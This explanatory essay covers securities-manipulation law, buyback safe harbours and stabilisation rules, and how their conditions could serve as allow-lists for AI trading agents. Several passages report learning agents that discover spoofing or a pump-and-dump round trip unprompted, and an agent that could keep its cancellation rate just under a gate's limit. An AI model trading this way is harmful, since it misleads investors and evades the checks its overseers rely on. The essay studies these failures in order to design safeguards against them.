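# Safe harbours and accepted market practices as allow-lists for trading agents

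## Two ways to tell a trader what it may do

Market manipulation is trading or spreading information in a way that misleads others about the supply of, demand for or price of a security. Securities law in the United States and the European Union mostly bans it in broad terms, and regulators and courts decide afterwards whether a particular trader's conduct falls under the ban. A few rules instead list what a trader may do, provided it meets exact conditions on price, volume, timing and disclosure. In the US, Rule 10b-18 is such a list for companies buying back their own shares. Other lists cover underwriters supporting the price of newly sold shares and brokers working under an EU accepted market practice, which is one that a national regulator has formally accepted.

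Lawmakers wrote these lists for people and firms, but an engineer could also program an AI trading agent to do only what a list permits. Some background on how share trading works and how the law defines its abuse helps explain why anyone would want that.

Most exchanges run an order book, a live list of unfilled orders. The bid is the highest price any buyer in the book is offering, and the ask is the lowest price any seller is offering. Suppose the bid is $10.10 and the ask is $10.20. A trader in a hurry pays $10.20 and gets the shares at once. A patient trader posts a passive order, say to buy at $10.09, which waits in the book until a seller accepts that price or the trader cancels. Other traders can see the waiting orders. Heavy buying interest just below the bid suggests to them that the price is about to rise, and some will buy in response. A trader can therefore benefit from posting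 an order it doesn't want filled. The US Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution.

### What the law forbids

Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, now in the U.S. Code, bans a series of transactions that creates real or apparent active trading in a security, or moves its price, if the purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. Almost any large buyer trades in a way that fits this description, so whether the trading is illegal usually depends on its purpose. Section 10(b), in the U.S. Code's *Manipulative and deceptive devices*, is broader and vaguer. It bans "any manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" that breaks the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The best known of those rules, Rule 10b-5 (*Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*, Code of Federal Regulations, 1948),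 covers schemes to defraud, misleading statements, and any practice that operates as a fraud. Neither Section 10(b) nor the rule defines "manipulative", so the courts have had to supply the meaning.

American law puts a great deal of weight on intent. In June 1990 the brokerage Global America took an Alaskan vodka maker public, and for about seven months it propped up the price by keeping its own bids high and buying the stock that nobody else wanted. When Global closed, the price fell about 75% in a day. Its chairman and its trader argued that the trades were real, with real customers and real money, and that the firm had lost $1.4 million on them. But the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the sanctions in 2001. The judges wrote in *Markowski v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (FindLaw) that Congress had decided that manipulation "can be illegal solely because of the actor's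 purpose". They conceded that this purpose is hard to identify, because a manipulator and an investor who believes in the company may both accumulate stock and post high bids.

The Second Circuit's *Credit Suisse 2d Cir Decision* (2021) took the same view of a much larger trade. Credit Suisse had sold notes whose value moved opposite to an index of futures on US stock market volatility. Volatility jumped on February 5, 2018, and within 15 minutes of the close the bank hedged itself by buying more than 105,000 of those futures, roughly a quarter of the market. The notes fell from $72.59 at the close to just over $4 by 4:15 p.m. Such hedging is ordinarily lawful, and this trading was visible to anyone. Investors alleged that the bank had issued millions of extra notes so that its own hedging would destroy their value. The court, which had to take the allegations as true at that stage, let the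 manipulation claim go ahead. It held that in some cases "scienter is the only factor that distinguishes legitimate trading from improper manipulation", scienter being the legal term for a guilty state of mind. The court still required some misrepresentation or nondisclosure before open-market trading could count as manipulation.

A year later, other Second Circuit judges considered the same argument in a layering case, *SEC v. Vali Mgmt. Partners* (2022). Layering means placing many orders on one side of the book to fake supply or demand. In an order without precedential force, the judges upheld penalties of $7.5 million on each of three defendants and declined to require the SEC to prove that false information had produced an artificial market impact.

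The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), the Market Abuse Regulation (MAR), defines manipulation first by its effect. Article 12 of the consolidated text (European Union, 2024) covers any trade, order or other behaviour likely to send a false signal about supply, demand or price, or likely to hold a price at an artificial level. This part of the definition requires no bad purpose, and the defence requires both a legitimate reason and conformity with an accepted market practice. Under the same article, placing, changing or cancelling orders by algorithmic or high-frequency strategies counts as manipulation if it has such an effect by clogging the venue's systems, making genuine orders harder to pick out, or starting or feeding a trend. These examples are not exhaustive, according to the recitals. The indicators in the regulation's annex are not exhaustive either, and none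 of them necessarily amounts to manipulation in itself.

Whether trading is legal depends mainly on the trader's purpose under American law, and mainly on the trading's actual or likely effect under European law. A single order is not enough to establish either. An order to buy 5,000 shares at $10.09 looks the same whether the sender wants the shares or wants other people to notice the bid, and its effect depends on the rest of the book and on what the sender does a minute later.

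### One order, two lists

A trading agent's instructions can be written as a deny-list, which forbids the listed actions and permits all others, or as an allow-list, which permits only the listed actions. Either list could be built into a gate, which checks each order before it reaches the market and can reject it.

Suppose an agent owns 2,000 shares and sends the order just described, to buy 5,000 at $10.09 when the bid is $10.10 and the last trade was at $10.15. Once others have bid the price up, the agent will sell its 2,000 shares and cancel the order.

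The deny-list has an entry against spoofing, but the gate cannot apply it as written because an order message has no field for intent. The engineer therefore substitutes a measurable rule, perhaps one that rejects new orders from any account that cancelled more than 90% of its orders in the past hour. The agent's order passes because it is the first of the day. An agent that learns from experience would also have an incentive to keep its cancellation rate just under the limit.

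For the allow-list, the engineer might borrow two conditions from ESMA's *Points for convergence in relation to MAR accepted market practices* (2017). ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, drew them up for liquidity contracts, under which a company pays a broker to post buy and sell orders in the company's own shares. A buy order may not be priced above the higher of the last independent trade and the highest independent bid, where "independent" means from somebody else. Trades in a liquid share may not exceed 15% of average daily volume, measured over the previous 20 to 30 sessions. If that average is 100,000 shares, the cap is 15,000. The order passes these conditions too, because it is priced below $10.15 and stays under the cap even if it fills completely.

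The allow-list stops the spoof if the engineer lists buying and selling within these limits but leaves out cancelling, which ESMA's conditions don't mention. When the agent sells its 2,000 shares and then tries to withdraw the bid, the gate blocks the withdrawal without having to work out the agent's intent. The bid stays in the book, where anyone can sell the agent 5,000 shares at $10.09, which makes the spoof expensive.

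If the order's price rises to $10.18, the deny-list allows it because no entry covers it. The allow-list blocks it for exceeding $10.15, although a trader who simply wants the shares does nothing wrong by bidding $10.18. An incomplete allow-list blocks honest trades like this one, rather than letting abuse through as an incomplete deny-list does.

### What a safe harbour leaves open

Rule 10b-18 is a safe harbour, a legal rule under which conduct that meets stated conditions does not count as a violation on the stated grounds. It is not a ready-made allow-list, because conduct outside a safe harbour is not automatically illegal. SEC staff call the rule "voluntary" in the SEC's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 10b-18* (2017), and say that purchases outside its conditions raise no presumption of manipulation. When the SEC amended the rule in 2003, it described it as "not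 the exclusive means" of buying back shares without manipulating the market. The exemptions in MAR, the European Union regulation, work the same way. Under its recitals, a buyback or a price-support operation that fails to qualify is not market abuse for that reason alone.

A company that pays a cent more than the safe harbour's price limit loses its protection, but a regulator who objects still has to make the case from the facts. An agent restricted by an allow-list with the same limit cannot make the purchase.

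Meeting the conditions does not guarantee that a trade is legal. SEC staff warn that repurchases can satisfy every condition and still break the law, for instance when a company buys while holding material non-public information or as part of a scheme to push up the closing price. The EU regulator can likewise find an infringement within an accepted market practice if the trader had an illegitimate reason. In both systems, then, regulators may still question a trade whether or not it meets the conditions. If an engineer copies those conditions into a gate, the gate will refuse every trade that fails them, even though the law would judge such trades case by case. It will also send every trade that meets them, including those that are illegal for some other reason.

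People will complain about the first change because it makes them lose trades. The second is easier to overlook but probably matters more for safety, since it can make a list look like a legal guarantee when it isn't one. Both changes are engineering choices that don't follow from the legal texts, so they need their own justification.

### Agents that find their own strategies

The case for such strictness is weaker for a conventional trading program, because somebody wrote the strategy and can explain its purpose. In reinforcement learning, nobody writes the strategy. The programmer specifies a reward, usually profit, and the agent tries actions in a real or simulated market and repeats those that raised the reward. It may arrive at a strategy that its designer never considered, and a deny-list can only include what somebody has considered.

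Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, built a small artificial market to test how readily this happens. It has one share and 21 trading steps, and the agent must start and finish with no holdings, so it cannot profit merely by owning something that goes up. Trading a quantity v permanently moves the market price by θ·v^δ, up for a purchase and down for a sale. The exponent δ is between 0 and 1, so doubling an order less than doubles this impact. The agent also gets a temporarily worse price on its own trade, by κ·v, so the total cost of this effect grows with the square of the order. All other price movements are random noise.

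The exponent creates the loophole, which lets a trader push the price up by buying slowly and then sell everything at once. At the value the study used, δ = 0.1, buying one unit in each of 20 steps raises the price by 20θ, while selling all 20 units in one step lowers it by only about 1.35θ. The temporary cost limits this strategy by penalizing the large final sale.

Tsaknaki and colleagues use only two trading speeds to prove that a profitable round trip exists. The agent buys an amount α in each of the first n steps and sells at a constant rate in the remaining ones. Expected profit is A·α^(1+δ) − B·α², where A reflects the gains from permanent impact and B the temporary costs, and neither depends on α. Since 1+δ is less than 2, shrinking α reduces the cost faster than the gain, so if A is positive, a small enough α is profitable. With T steps in all, A is positive whenever n + 1 exceeds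 (T − n − 1)·(n/(T − n))^δ. Buying in every step but the last always satisfies this, because the right-hand side is then zero. One possible objection is that the argument relies on very small trades, for which the formula gives an impact per share that grows without limit. Real markets trade in minimum price steps and cannot behave this way for arbitrarily small trades.

An agent will not necessarily find a loophole that exists. The researchers trained their agent with deep deterministic policy gradient, a method in which one neural network chooses the size of each trade and a second estimates how good the choice was. The agent's only inputs were its holdings, the time and the price. After 500 practice rounds, it had settled on buying for 20 steps and selling everything in the last one, a small pump-and-dump. The researchers compared it with a conventional optimiser that was given the correct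 formula but had to estimate θ, δ and κ from 500 or 5,000 simulated executions. The table shows average final cash in test simulations, in ten-thousandths of a currency unit.

| Volatility | Learning agent, 500 rounds | Known formula, 500 executions | Known formula, 5,000 executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 11 (not significant) | −5,942 | −4,082 |
| 0.0030 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 |
| 0.0020 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 |

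At the middle noise level, the learning agent made a small but statistically significant profit and beat an optimiser that had the right formula and ten times the data. With less noise, the optimiser beat the agent. At the highest level, no trading method made a reliable profit, even an optimiser that knew the true parameters. This was the realistic level, which the researchers derived from Microsoft's share price in April 2018. The agent succeeded only when the noise was less than a fifth of that level.

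The training reward is another reason for caution. It credited the agent for buying at each step, although buying costs cash, and when the researchers reversed the sign, the agent sold first instead. So the direction of the strategy came from the reward formula, and it is hard to tell how much of the steady accumulation did too. The result still shows that, in a market that rewards a manipulative round trip, an agent can learn one without being given a description of it.

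"Manipulation" is defined mathematically here as a round trip with positive expected profit from the trader's own price impact. Nobody in the model intends to induce anyone to buy, so the American purpose test is awkward to apply, and the European effects test somewhat less so. Tsaknaki and colleagues suggest building explicit no-manipulation constraints into training. One candidate is a shield, a component that computes which actions a learning agent may choose next.

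An earlier paper, *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022), targeted one named abuse, spoofing. In a simulated market, a profit-seeking agent learned to spoof unprompted. Byrd then used a trained spoofing detector to reduce the agent's rewards or re-rank its choices, which cut the detector's average score from 0.755 to 0.072 or less and kept about a third of the profit. A more restricted agent in the same market could only buy, sell out or do nothing. With no way to cancel orders, it could not spoof, but it earned about $405 a day, while the guided agents earned around $20,000.

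## Company share buybacks

Some companies buy back their own shares to supply employee option plans, and others do it to return cash to shareholders without paying a dividend. But a company can also benefit from a higher share price, for example when it pays for an acquisition in shares, pledges them as collateral or sells new ones. Buying in the open market is one way to raise the price, as the SEC (2010) observed in a proposal to revise its buyback rule. A buyback can also raise the price without being intended to, so a company can face a manipulation claim over an honest programme.

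Rule 10b-18 reduces this risk for companies that meet four daily conditions on the broker, time, price and volume of their purchases. It covers open-market purchases of common stock in the United States, but not options, preferred shares or purchases abroad. It also does not cover privately negotiated purchases, although SEC staff say a company can make those on the same day without losing protection for its market purchases or using up its volume limit.

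### The four conditions

Under the SEC's rule, a company must route all the purchases it solicits on a given day through one broker or dealer. If it used ten, other traders might think ten separate customers wanted the stock. The condition does not apply when a broker approaches the company unprompted with shares to sell.

The company may not make the first reported trade of the day, and it must stop buying 30 minutes before the close. Investors read the first and last trades as signs of how strong demand is, so a purchase at those moments can influence opinion more than the same purchase at noon. The company may continue until 10 minutes before the close if its stock trades at least $1 million a day on average and has a public float (the shares not held by insiders and affiliates) worth at least $150 million. The SEC (2003) introduced this exception because a single buyer has more trouble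 moving the closing price of a heavily traded stock.

The company may not pay more than the highest independent bid or the last independent trade price, whichever is higher. It can match a price set by others but cannot be the first to raise it. Under the staff's reading, trades smaller than a round lot (usually 100 shares) do not count as the last trade, so nobody can raise the limit for an order of thousands by buying a single share at a higher price.

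The volume condition is meant to stop a company from dominating the market in its own stock. It limits the company's purchases to 25% of average daily volume, measured over the four calendar weeks before the week of the purchase. The company's own purchases count towards this average, so the limit is looser than it looks. Suppose everyone else trades V shares a day and the company always buys the maximum. The average A then settles where A = V + A/4, so A is 4V/3 and the company buys V/3, or one share for every three that everyone else trades. The limit also depends on past volume rather than the current day's. If the average is 800,000 shares, the company may buy 200,000 on a quiet day when everyone else trades only 200,000, which makes it the buyer in half of all trading.

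Once a week, the company may ignore the volume limit and buy a single block instead, provided it makes no other purchase under the rule that day. A block is a purchase worth at least $200,000, or at least 5,000 shares worth at least $50,000. For thinly traded stocks, a smaller purchase can qualify if it is large relative to the usual volume. A block has no maximum size.

The safe harbour is also unavailable when a company has an unusually strong reason to want a high share price. A company cannot use it during the restricted period around an offering of its shares, or for purchases under a tender offer (a public offer to buy shares directly from their holders). After a merger is announced, the protection generally stops until the deal closes or the target's shareholders have voted. The SEC cited press reports of banks that had bought back stock during a contested takeover to make their rival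 offers worth more. The merger restriction does not apply to an all-cash deal with no period for valuing the shares, since a higher share price would not change what the buyer pays.

A company can continue routine buying during a merger, but its daily limit drops to the lower of 25% of average volume and its own average daily purchases over the previous three full months. In one of the staff's examples, a company with a usual limit of 50,000 shares had been buying 10,000 a day, so it may continue to buy 10,000 a day. The limit is zero for a company that made no purchases in those three months.

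### One day of orders

Suppose an average of 800,000 of a company's shares, worth about $32 million, trade each day, and its float is worth $2 billion. The highest independent bid is $40.10, the last independent trade was at $40.05, and somebody else has made the opening trade. The price ceiling is therefore $40.10, the volume limit is 200,000 shares, and the company may buy until 3:50 p.m.

An agent running the buyback proposes five orders. For simplicity, the independent prices stay the same all day and any permitted order fills immediately.

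| Time | Shares | Price | Broker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 a.m. | 60,000 | $40.10 | A | Permitted |
| 11:00 a.m. | 10,000 | $40.12 | A | Refused: two cents above the ceiling |
| 1:00 p.m. | 150,000 | $40.10 | A | Refused: the day's total would reach 210,000 |
| 2:30 p.m. | 20,000 | $40.05 | B | Refused: second broker |
| 3:52 p.m. | 20,000 | $40.05 | A | Refused: last ten minutes |

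Suppose the $40.12 order was an attempt to pay the ask. Any other buyer could do that, but the company's price ceiling doesn't depend on the ask. The company may pay the ask only if an independent trade has just happened at that price or higher, so it usually has to post a bid and wait for a seller.

The agent could bring the 1:00 p.m. order within the safe harbour by cutting it to 140,000 shares. It could not treat the order as a block because it had already bought shares that morning, even though 150,000 shares at $40.10 cost about $6 million, thirty times the minimum for a block. Without the morning purchase, it could have bought a block of 150,000 shares, or of a million if it found a seller at a permitted price.

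Leaving aside after-hours trading and market-wide halts, the conditions fit in a short rule. Permit a purchase only if all of these hold:

1. The order is for the company's own common stock on a US market, the stock has at least four full weeks of trading history, and no exclusion for an offering, tender offer or merger applies.
2. The broker is the one the company has already used today, or the company has not used one yet.
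3. An independent opening trade has taken place, and the time is earlier than 10 minutes before the close (30 minutes for less traded stocks).
4. Price ≤ the higher of the highest independent bid and the last independent trade.
5. Shares bought today + shares in this order ≤ 0.25 × average daily volume. Alternatively, the order is a block, the company has bought nothing else today and will buy nothing more, and it has not used this week's block exception.

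Because the price ceiling depends on independent bids and trades, the gate has to exclude the company's own, along with those of affiliates that buy in concert with it. If the company's bid of $40.10 is the best in the book and the next one is $40.06, the company's bid cannot set the ceiling. A gate that took the best bid from a public data feed would let the agent use its own earlier order to justify its price.

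### When the market moves after the check

SEC staff test the conditions when an order executes, not when the company enters it. Suppose part of the morning order at $40.10 is still waiting in the book. The other bids fall to $40.02, an independent trade occurs at $40.04, and then a seller accepts the company's bid. The company has paid six cents above the ceiling, even though the order was within the ceiling when the gate approved it.

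A single purchase that breaches a condition removes the protection from everything the company bought that day, including purchases that met every condition. This happens even if the company told its broker to comply. If a company buys 200,000 shares in a day through 200 purchases, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaching a condition, the probability that all of them comply is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. The company would lose its protection on almost one day in five. In practice the breaches would probably cluster in fast markets, so fewer days might be affected, but a regulator is more likely to examine trading on those days.

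The SEC acknowledged in its 2010 proposal that rapidly changing quotes had made it increasingly difficult for a company to meet the price condition on every purchase. It proposed to limit the all-day penalty in fast-moving markets and to relax the price condition for some purchases at the day's volume-weighted average price. That average is the total money spent on a stock that day divided by the number of shares traded, and many large investors use it as a benchmark. But the April 2022 edition of the rule still has the all-day penalty and lists no amendment after 2005.

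The AI agent or the gate therefore has to check bids against the ceiling both at order entry and while they wait, and lower or withdraw them if the ceiling falls below them. This conflicts with the earlier idea of stopping spoofing by leaving cancellation off the allow-list, because a buyback agent that could not cancel would be stuck with bids that had become too high.

An engineer could permit cancellation only when a bid exceeds the current ceiling. That would still block the simplest spoof, where the agent cancels after the price has gone up. But it would weaken the deterrent, because the agent could cancel its bid in a falling market, when a seller is most likely to accept it. The engineer could also have the agent bid below the ceiling, say by two cents, and accept that the company will buy fewer shares.

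### Compliant orders in an unlawful scheme

The protection is narrow. Under the rule, a compliant purchase does not count as manipulation "solely by reason of" its time, price or amount, or the number of brokers used. A regulator with other evidence, such as emails about the reason for the programme, can still bring a case. The rule's preliminary notes also deny the safe harbour to purchases that comply technically but are part of a plan or scheme to evade the securities laws.

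Suppose a company has a loan that its lender can call in if the shares close below $40. The finance director tells the agent to buy 200,000 shares every day until the company has refinanced. The agent never bids above the independent price, never trades in the last ten minutes and always uses the same broker, so all of its orders meet the safe harbour's conditions. But the rule does not protect the programme, because its purpose is to keep the closing price above $40. SEC staff also exclude a buyback that hides a different motive, such as inflating short-term earnings.

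A company that only wanted to retire shares could send the same orders. Tightening the limits cannot fix this, because a smaller order can belong to the same scheme. The check has to happen earlier, when somebody decides to start the programme, sets its size and chooses the agent's objective. If a learning agent's reward rises with the company's share price, it has an incentive to support the price even though nobody told it to. If it is rewarded for buying a fixed number of shares as cheaply as possible, a higher price lowers its reward, at least until it has finished buying.

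The definition of a block depends partly on what the company knows. Shares do not qualify if a dealer accumulated them to sell to the company and the company knows this or has reason to know it. In a staff example, a market maker (a dealer who continually quotes prices to buyers and sellers) acquires 2,000 shares one week and 3,000 the next, then offers the company all 5,000. Whether these shares are a block depends on why the market maker held them and what the company had reason to know. A gate that checks only size and price will sometimes misclassify such an offer.

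### How the conditions changed

Rule 10b-18 could have been a true allow-list. The SEC had been considering how to regulate buybacks since 1967, and in 1970, 1973 and 1980 it proposed Rule 13e-2, which would have required disclosure and made it illegal for a company to exceed set limits on buybacks. In 1982 the SEC dropped that proposal and adopted the voluntary conditions of Rule 10b-18. It has since explained that the market for one company's stock can be very different from another's, so a purchase outside the limits may be honest.

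Many companies have treated the limits as binding anyway. When the New York Stock Exchange asked for a change in 1998, it told the SEC that companies were often reluctant to buy without the certainty of the safe harbour. It was mainly worried about the aftermath of a crash. US exchanges halt all trading when the market falls steeply, then at one-day falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. Sellers would need buyers when trading resumed, but the timing condition could exclude purchases at the reopening or in the last half hour of the day.

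The SEC (1999) lifted the timing condition for the trading session after a market-wide halt. All seven letters it received supported the change, and four also recommended a higher volume limit. The SEC declined to raise the limit then, but in 2003 it raised it for such sessions from 25% to 100% of average daily volume. An engineer who copied only the rule's ordinary conditions would bring back the restrictions that these two amendments relaxed. The exception is easy to program because it depends on a public event, a market-wide halt of 30 minutes or more.

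Until the 2003 amendments, block purchases did not count towards the 25% limit, so a company could buy as much as it liked if it bought in large enough blocks. By then, block trades made up about half of all market activity. The SEC proposed to abolish the exception, and all 26 comment letters that discussed the proposal opposed it. Companies with thinly traded shares said their programmes would take much longer without blocks. Other critics argued that nobody had produced evidence that block purchases were abusive.

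The SEC answered that evidence of significant abuse might be needed before prohibiting an activity, but that a safe harbour should "facilitate only those activities that clearly present no cause for regulatory concern". It applied the limit to blocks, with the weekly exception to accommodate companies with low trading volumes.

By the same reasoning, anyone who wants to add an entry to any allow-list should show that the conduct is safe, whereas an addition to a deny-list calls for evidence of harm. But the SEC could reasonably be strict because its list was voluntary. When companies objected in the same rulemaking that they were reluctant to buy outside the safe harbour, the SEC replied that they remained free to do so. An agent behind a gate cannot make trades outside its list, so leaving a harmless trade off the list does more harm. Anyone who applies the SEC's strict standard of proof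 to a gate should probably also provide a way for a person to approve exceptions.

### The 2026 order on defence contractors

The latest attempt to change the safe harbour concerns defence production more than manipulation. In the White House's *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (2026), an executive order of January 7, President Trump accused large defence contractors of spending on buybacks and dividends at the expense of production. He told the Secretary of War to identify underperforming contractors and to put clauses in future contracts forbidding buybacks while a contractor is underperforming. He also told the SEC's chairman to consider amending Rule 10b-18 so that the contractors identified could not use the safe harbour.

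In *Share Repurchases Back in the Spotlight*, Lynn (2026) called such an amendment unprecedented, because it would make the safe harbour depend on something other than protection from manipulation claims. He also doubted that it would have much effect, since contractors could still buy back shares outside the safe harbour. According to the National Law Review, the SEC would have to propose the change and take public comments, typically for 30 to 60 days. The Review considered contractors theoretically free to buy back stock until then, although the order was written to take effect immediately.

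There is little sign that the SEC has acted. The rule does not appear in the SEC's *Regulatory Flexibility Agenda* (2026), which staff compiled in May, but the printed version contains only proposals that need an analysis of their effect on small businesses. *The Spring Reg Flex Agenda* (Romanek, 2026) counts 36 planned proposals and names 16, none of which concerns buybacks. Neither list rules out a proposal, and the SEC can act on matters outside its agenda.

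According to KSL's *Lee, Warren find common ground on limiting stock buybacks for defense companies*, the order has in effect limited some buybacks by large defence contractors. Semafor reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would require contractors to get the Pentagon's approval before buying back stock or paying dividends. The provision has sponsors from both parties, and industry groups have lobbied hard against it. On November 16, Toomey (2026) was still arguing, in *The defense bill provision that would leave our warfighters less safe*, that the provision would hurt competition, shareholders and the military.

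A contract clause or a statute can stop a buyback, whereas removing a company from a voluntary safe harbour only makes its buyback riskier. But if the company's trading agent may buy only when Rule 10b-18 applies, an amendment of the kind the order requested would halt a lawful programme, even though lawyers regard such a measure as mostly symbolic. Whoever maintains the agent's allow-list should therefore decide in advance whether a change in the legal rule automatically changes the agent's permissions.

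### The European exemption

Article 5 of MAR sets out the EU's list for buybacks, and Delegated Regulation 2016/1052 fills in the details. It protects more than the American rule because the EU's bans on insider dealing and market manipulation do not apply to trading under a qualifying programme. But the company has to meet more conditions, several of which concern the programme as a whole.

| | US Rule 10b-18 | EU exemption |
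|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No list of purposes | Reducing capital, meeting obligations from convertible debt, or supplying employee and management share plans |
| Price ceiling | Higher of highest independent bid and last independent trade, across US markets | Same formula, on the venue where the company buys |
| Daily volume | 25% of the average across US markets | 25% of the average on the venue where the company buys |
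| Time of day | No opening trade, none in the last 10 or 30 minutes | No orders during auctions, if the shares otherwise trade continuously |
| Sensitive periods | Exclusions for mergers, offerings and tender offers | No trading in closed periods or while delaying inside information, with exceptions |
| Selling | Not covered | No sales of own shares during the programme, with narrow exceptions |

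The two rules measure volume differently, which can greatly affect how much a company may buy on one exchange. Suppose 480,000 of the 800,000 shares in the worked example trade on the main exchange and the rest on other venues. Under the American formula, the company could buy its full 200,000 on the main exchange. Under the European formula, it could buy only 120,000 there and would have to buy the rest elsewhere. The EU also lets a company fix its average volume at the start, using the month before the month in which it announces the programme. This makes planning easier, but the figure can become badly out of date. If the company does not fix a figure, it uses the average for the 20 trading days before each purchase.

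A closed period is the 30 calendar days before a company publishes its half-year or annual results, when its managers are likely to know things that investors don't. Under the exemption, the company generally cannot buy its shares during that time unless it published the dates and quantities of its purchases at the outset, or a bank runs the programme and makes the trading decisions independently. In both cases, people who might hold inside information cannot use it to time the purchases.

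A company could design its buyback agent to follow a published schedule. The agent would then have no discretion over when to buy, so the company would have much less need to check what information the agent has. If the agent instead read internal documents and chose when to buy, the company would need that check, and a gate that looks only at orders could not perform it.

The ban on selling would also block the final step of the pump-and-dump that Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent learned, the sales that produced its profit. The steady buying beforehand could pass a buyback list's price and volume limits. A company can still gain from a higher share price in other ways, such as by paying for an acquisition with its shares. The EU's list of purposes is aimed at this, since it excludes programmes that collect shares for a takeover.

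Before a buyback programme starts, the company must publish its purpose, maximum cost, maximum number of shares and duration. The company then has seven trading sessions to report each day's purchases. Before the EU's Listing Act, a 2024 package meant to make stock market listing cheaper, the company had to report to the regulator of every venue where its shares traded. Since December 2024, it reports only to the regulator of the most liquid market, and it can publish its trades in aggregated form. The Act did not change the permitted purposes or the limits on price and volume.

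### Compliance and price effects

Few outsiders can check whether American companies keep to Rule 10b-18. Since 2004, companies have had to disclose all their buybacks, whether or not they used the safe harbour, but only as monthly totals. These totals don't show whether a company paid more than the rule allows or bought too late in the day, such as at 3:55 p.m. In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring daily figures, but a federal appeals court struck it down that December.

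Douglas Cook, Laurie Krigman and Chris Leach avoided this problem by asking companies for their trading records. They reported in the Journal of Business in 2003 that most purchases met the conditions, but few programmes met them throughout. This is roughly what one would expect from the arithmetic of the all-day penalty. The companies had volunteered their records, so they may have been more careful than average, and the trades date from the 1990s, before the 2003 amendments and before most trading was automated. An agent with a gate would produce a much better record as a by-product if the gate logged the ceiling and the remaining volume at every execution.

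A company can stay within the limits and still affect its share price. The rule is meant to minimise that effect, but a company buying up to a quarter of average volume is still a large buyer. In 2003 the SEC raised this concern, citing reports from the late 1990s that many companies were spending more than half their net income on buybacks intended to raise their share price. It added that these purchases often held prices far above where they would otherwise have been. The reports cover a period when block purchases were exempt from the volume limit, so they are weak evidence about companies that follow the present rule.

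Academic studies have been more favourable to buybacks. In a second article, published in 2004, Cook, Krigman and Leach found that on days when companies bought back shares, the bid-ask spread was narrower and imbalances between buy and sell orders moved the price less. Pascal Busch and Stefan Obernberger reported in 2017 that buybacks made share prices more accurate, which they attributed to companies supporting the price at around its fundamental value. They found no evidence that managers used buybacks to manipulate the price when selling their own stock or exercising options.

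Buybacks do seem to affect prices, and the average effect may be benign. But an average over many companies is poor evidence about any one of them, and trading data look much the same whether a company is supporting its share price at fundamental value or for the sake of a loan agreement. Monthly figures also cannot separate purchases that met the SEC's conditions from those that didn't. The studies therefore give some reason to think that ordinary buybacks are safe to permit, but they don't establish that the 25% limit or the ten-minute window makes them safe.

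## Supporting the price after a share offering

Underwriters, the banks that sell a company's new shares to investors, are allowed to buy the shares for a few weeks after an offering to stop the price from falling. This practice, called stabilisation, is meant to influence the price, whereas buyback limits exist to keep a company from moving its own share price.

In a typical offering, the underwriters buy all the new shares from the company at a small discount and resell them at a fixed offering price. If the market price drops below the offering price before they finish, investors can buy more cheaply in the market and the underwriters are left with the unsold shares. Underwriters now usually sell everything before trading starts, but they still worry about their reputation and about flipping, where investors resell within days and push the price down. *The economics of IPO stabilization,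 syndicates and naked shorts* (Jenkinson and Jones, 2007) cites a study of 1,331 initial public offerings (IPOs, a company's first sale of shares to the public), which found that the lead underwriter's own share price fell by an average of 0.92% when the new shares traded more than 5% below the offering price.

### Over-allotment and the greenshoe option

Suppose a company offers 10 million shares at $20, and the underwriters sell investors 11.5 million. This over-allotment leaves the underwriters short, meaning they owe 1.5 million shares that they don't own. To protect them, the company grants a greenshoe option, which lets them buy up to 1.5 million extra shares from the company at the offering price, usually within 30 days.

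If the price rises to $24, the underwriters exercise the option and deliver the extra shares without a loss. The company then sells 11.5 million shares in total. If the price falls to $19, they can buy 1.5 million shares in the market instead, which supports the price. They sold those shares for $30 million and pay $28.5 million, so they make $1.5 million.

Fees make the choice less obvious. Underwriters of a typical US IPO keep 7% of the offer price, or $1.40 a share here, including on greenshoe shares. Exercising the option therefore earns them $2.1 million at any market price, and buying shares in the market earns more only if the price is below $18.60. At $19, an agent told to maximise the underwriters' immediate profit would exercise the option and let the price fall.

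Some underwriters over-allot by more than the option covers, which creates a "naked short". If they sell another 500,000 shares, they have to buy those in the market whatever the price, and at $24 they lose $2 million. According to press reports that Jenkinson and Jones cite, a naked short in the 2002 IPO of the insurer Travelers cost its underwriters $21 million.

Most IPOs rise, so it is odd that banks take this risk at all. Jenkinson and Jones attribute this to the lead underwriter collecting most of the commission on the extra shares while sharing the losses with the other banks. In what they consider a typical split, the lead receives 76% of the selling commission and bears 32% of the losses. The commission is about 84 cents a share, or $420,000 on 500,000 shares. If the syndicate (the group of underwriters) buys the shares back at $20.50, it loses $250,000 overall, but the lead gains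 about $105,000 while the other banks lose about $355,000. An agent rewarded for the lead's profit would therefore over-allot more readily than one rewarded for the syndicate's.

### Rule 104

The SEC (1996) described stabilisation as "price-influencing activity intended to induce others to purchase the offered security". This is close to the definition of manipulation in Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act, and an agent forbidden to influence prices could not stabilise them. Congress dealt with stabilisation separately in Section 9(a)(6), which makes it illegal to peg, fix or stabilise a price in breach of the SEC's rules (FindLaw), so the SEC decides what is allowed.

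When the SEC wrote those rules as Regulation M in 1996, some commenters asked for voluntary safe harbours like the one for buybacks. The SEC refused because it wanted to prevent manipulation during offerings rather than prosecute it afterwards. Rule 104 of Regulation M therefore makes it illegal to stabilise a price outside the rule's conditions, and the SEC does not have to prove a manipulative purpose. This makes Rule 104 much closer to a true allow-list than Rule 10b-18 is. But as with buybacks, compliant trades remain subject to the general bans on fraud and manipulation, under eCFR's *Preliminary note; definitions*.

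The current text, in CustomsMobile's *Stabilizing and other activities in connection with an offering*, allows stabilising only to prevent or slow a fall in the price. A stabilising bid may not exceed the offering price. Where the market permits or requires it, an independent bid at the same price takes priority over the stabilising bid, however small the independent bid is. The syndicate may have only one stabilising bid at a given price in any one market. It may not stabilise in an at-the-market offering, which has no fixed price to support.

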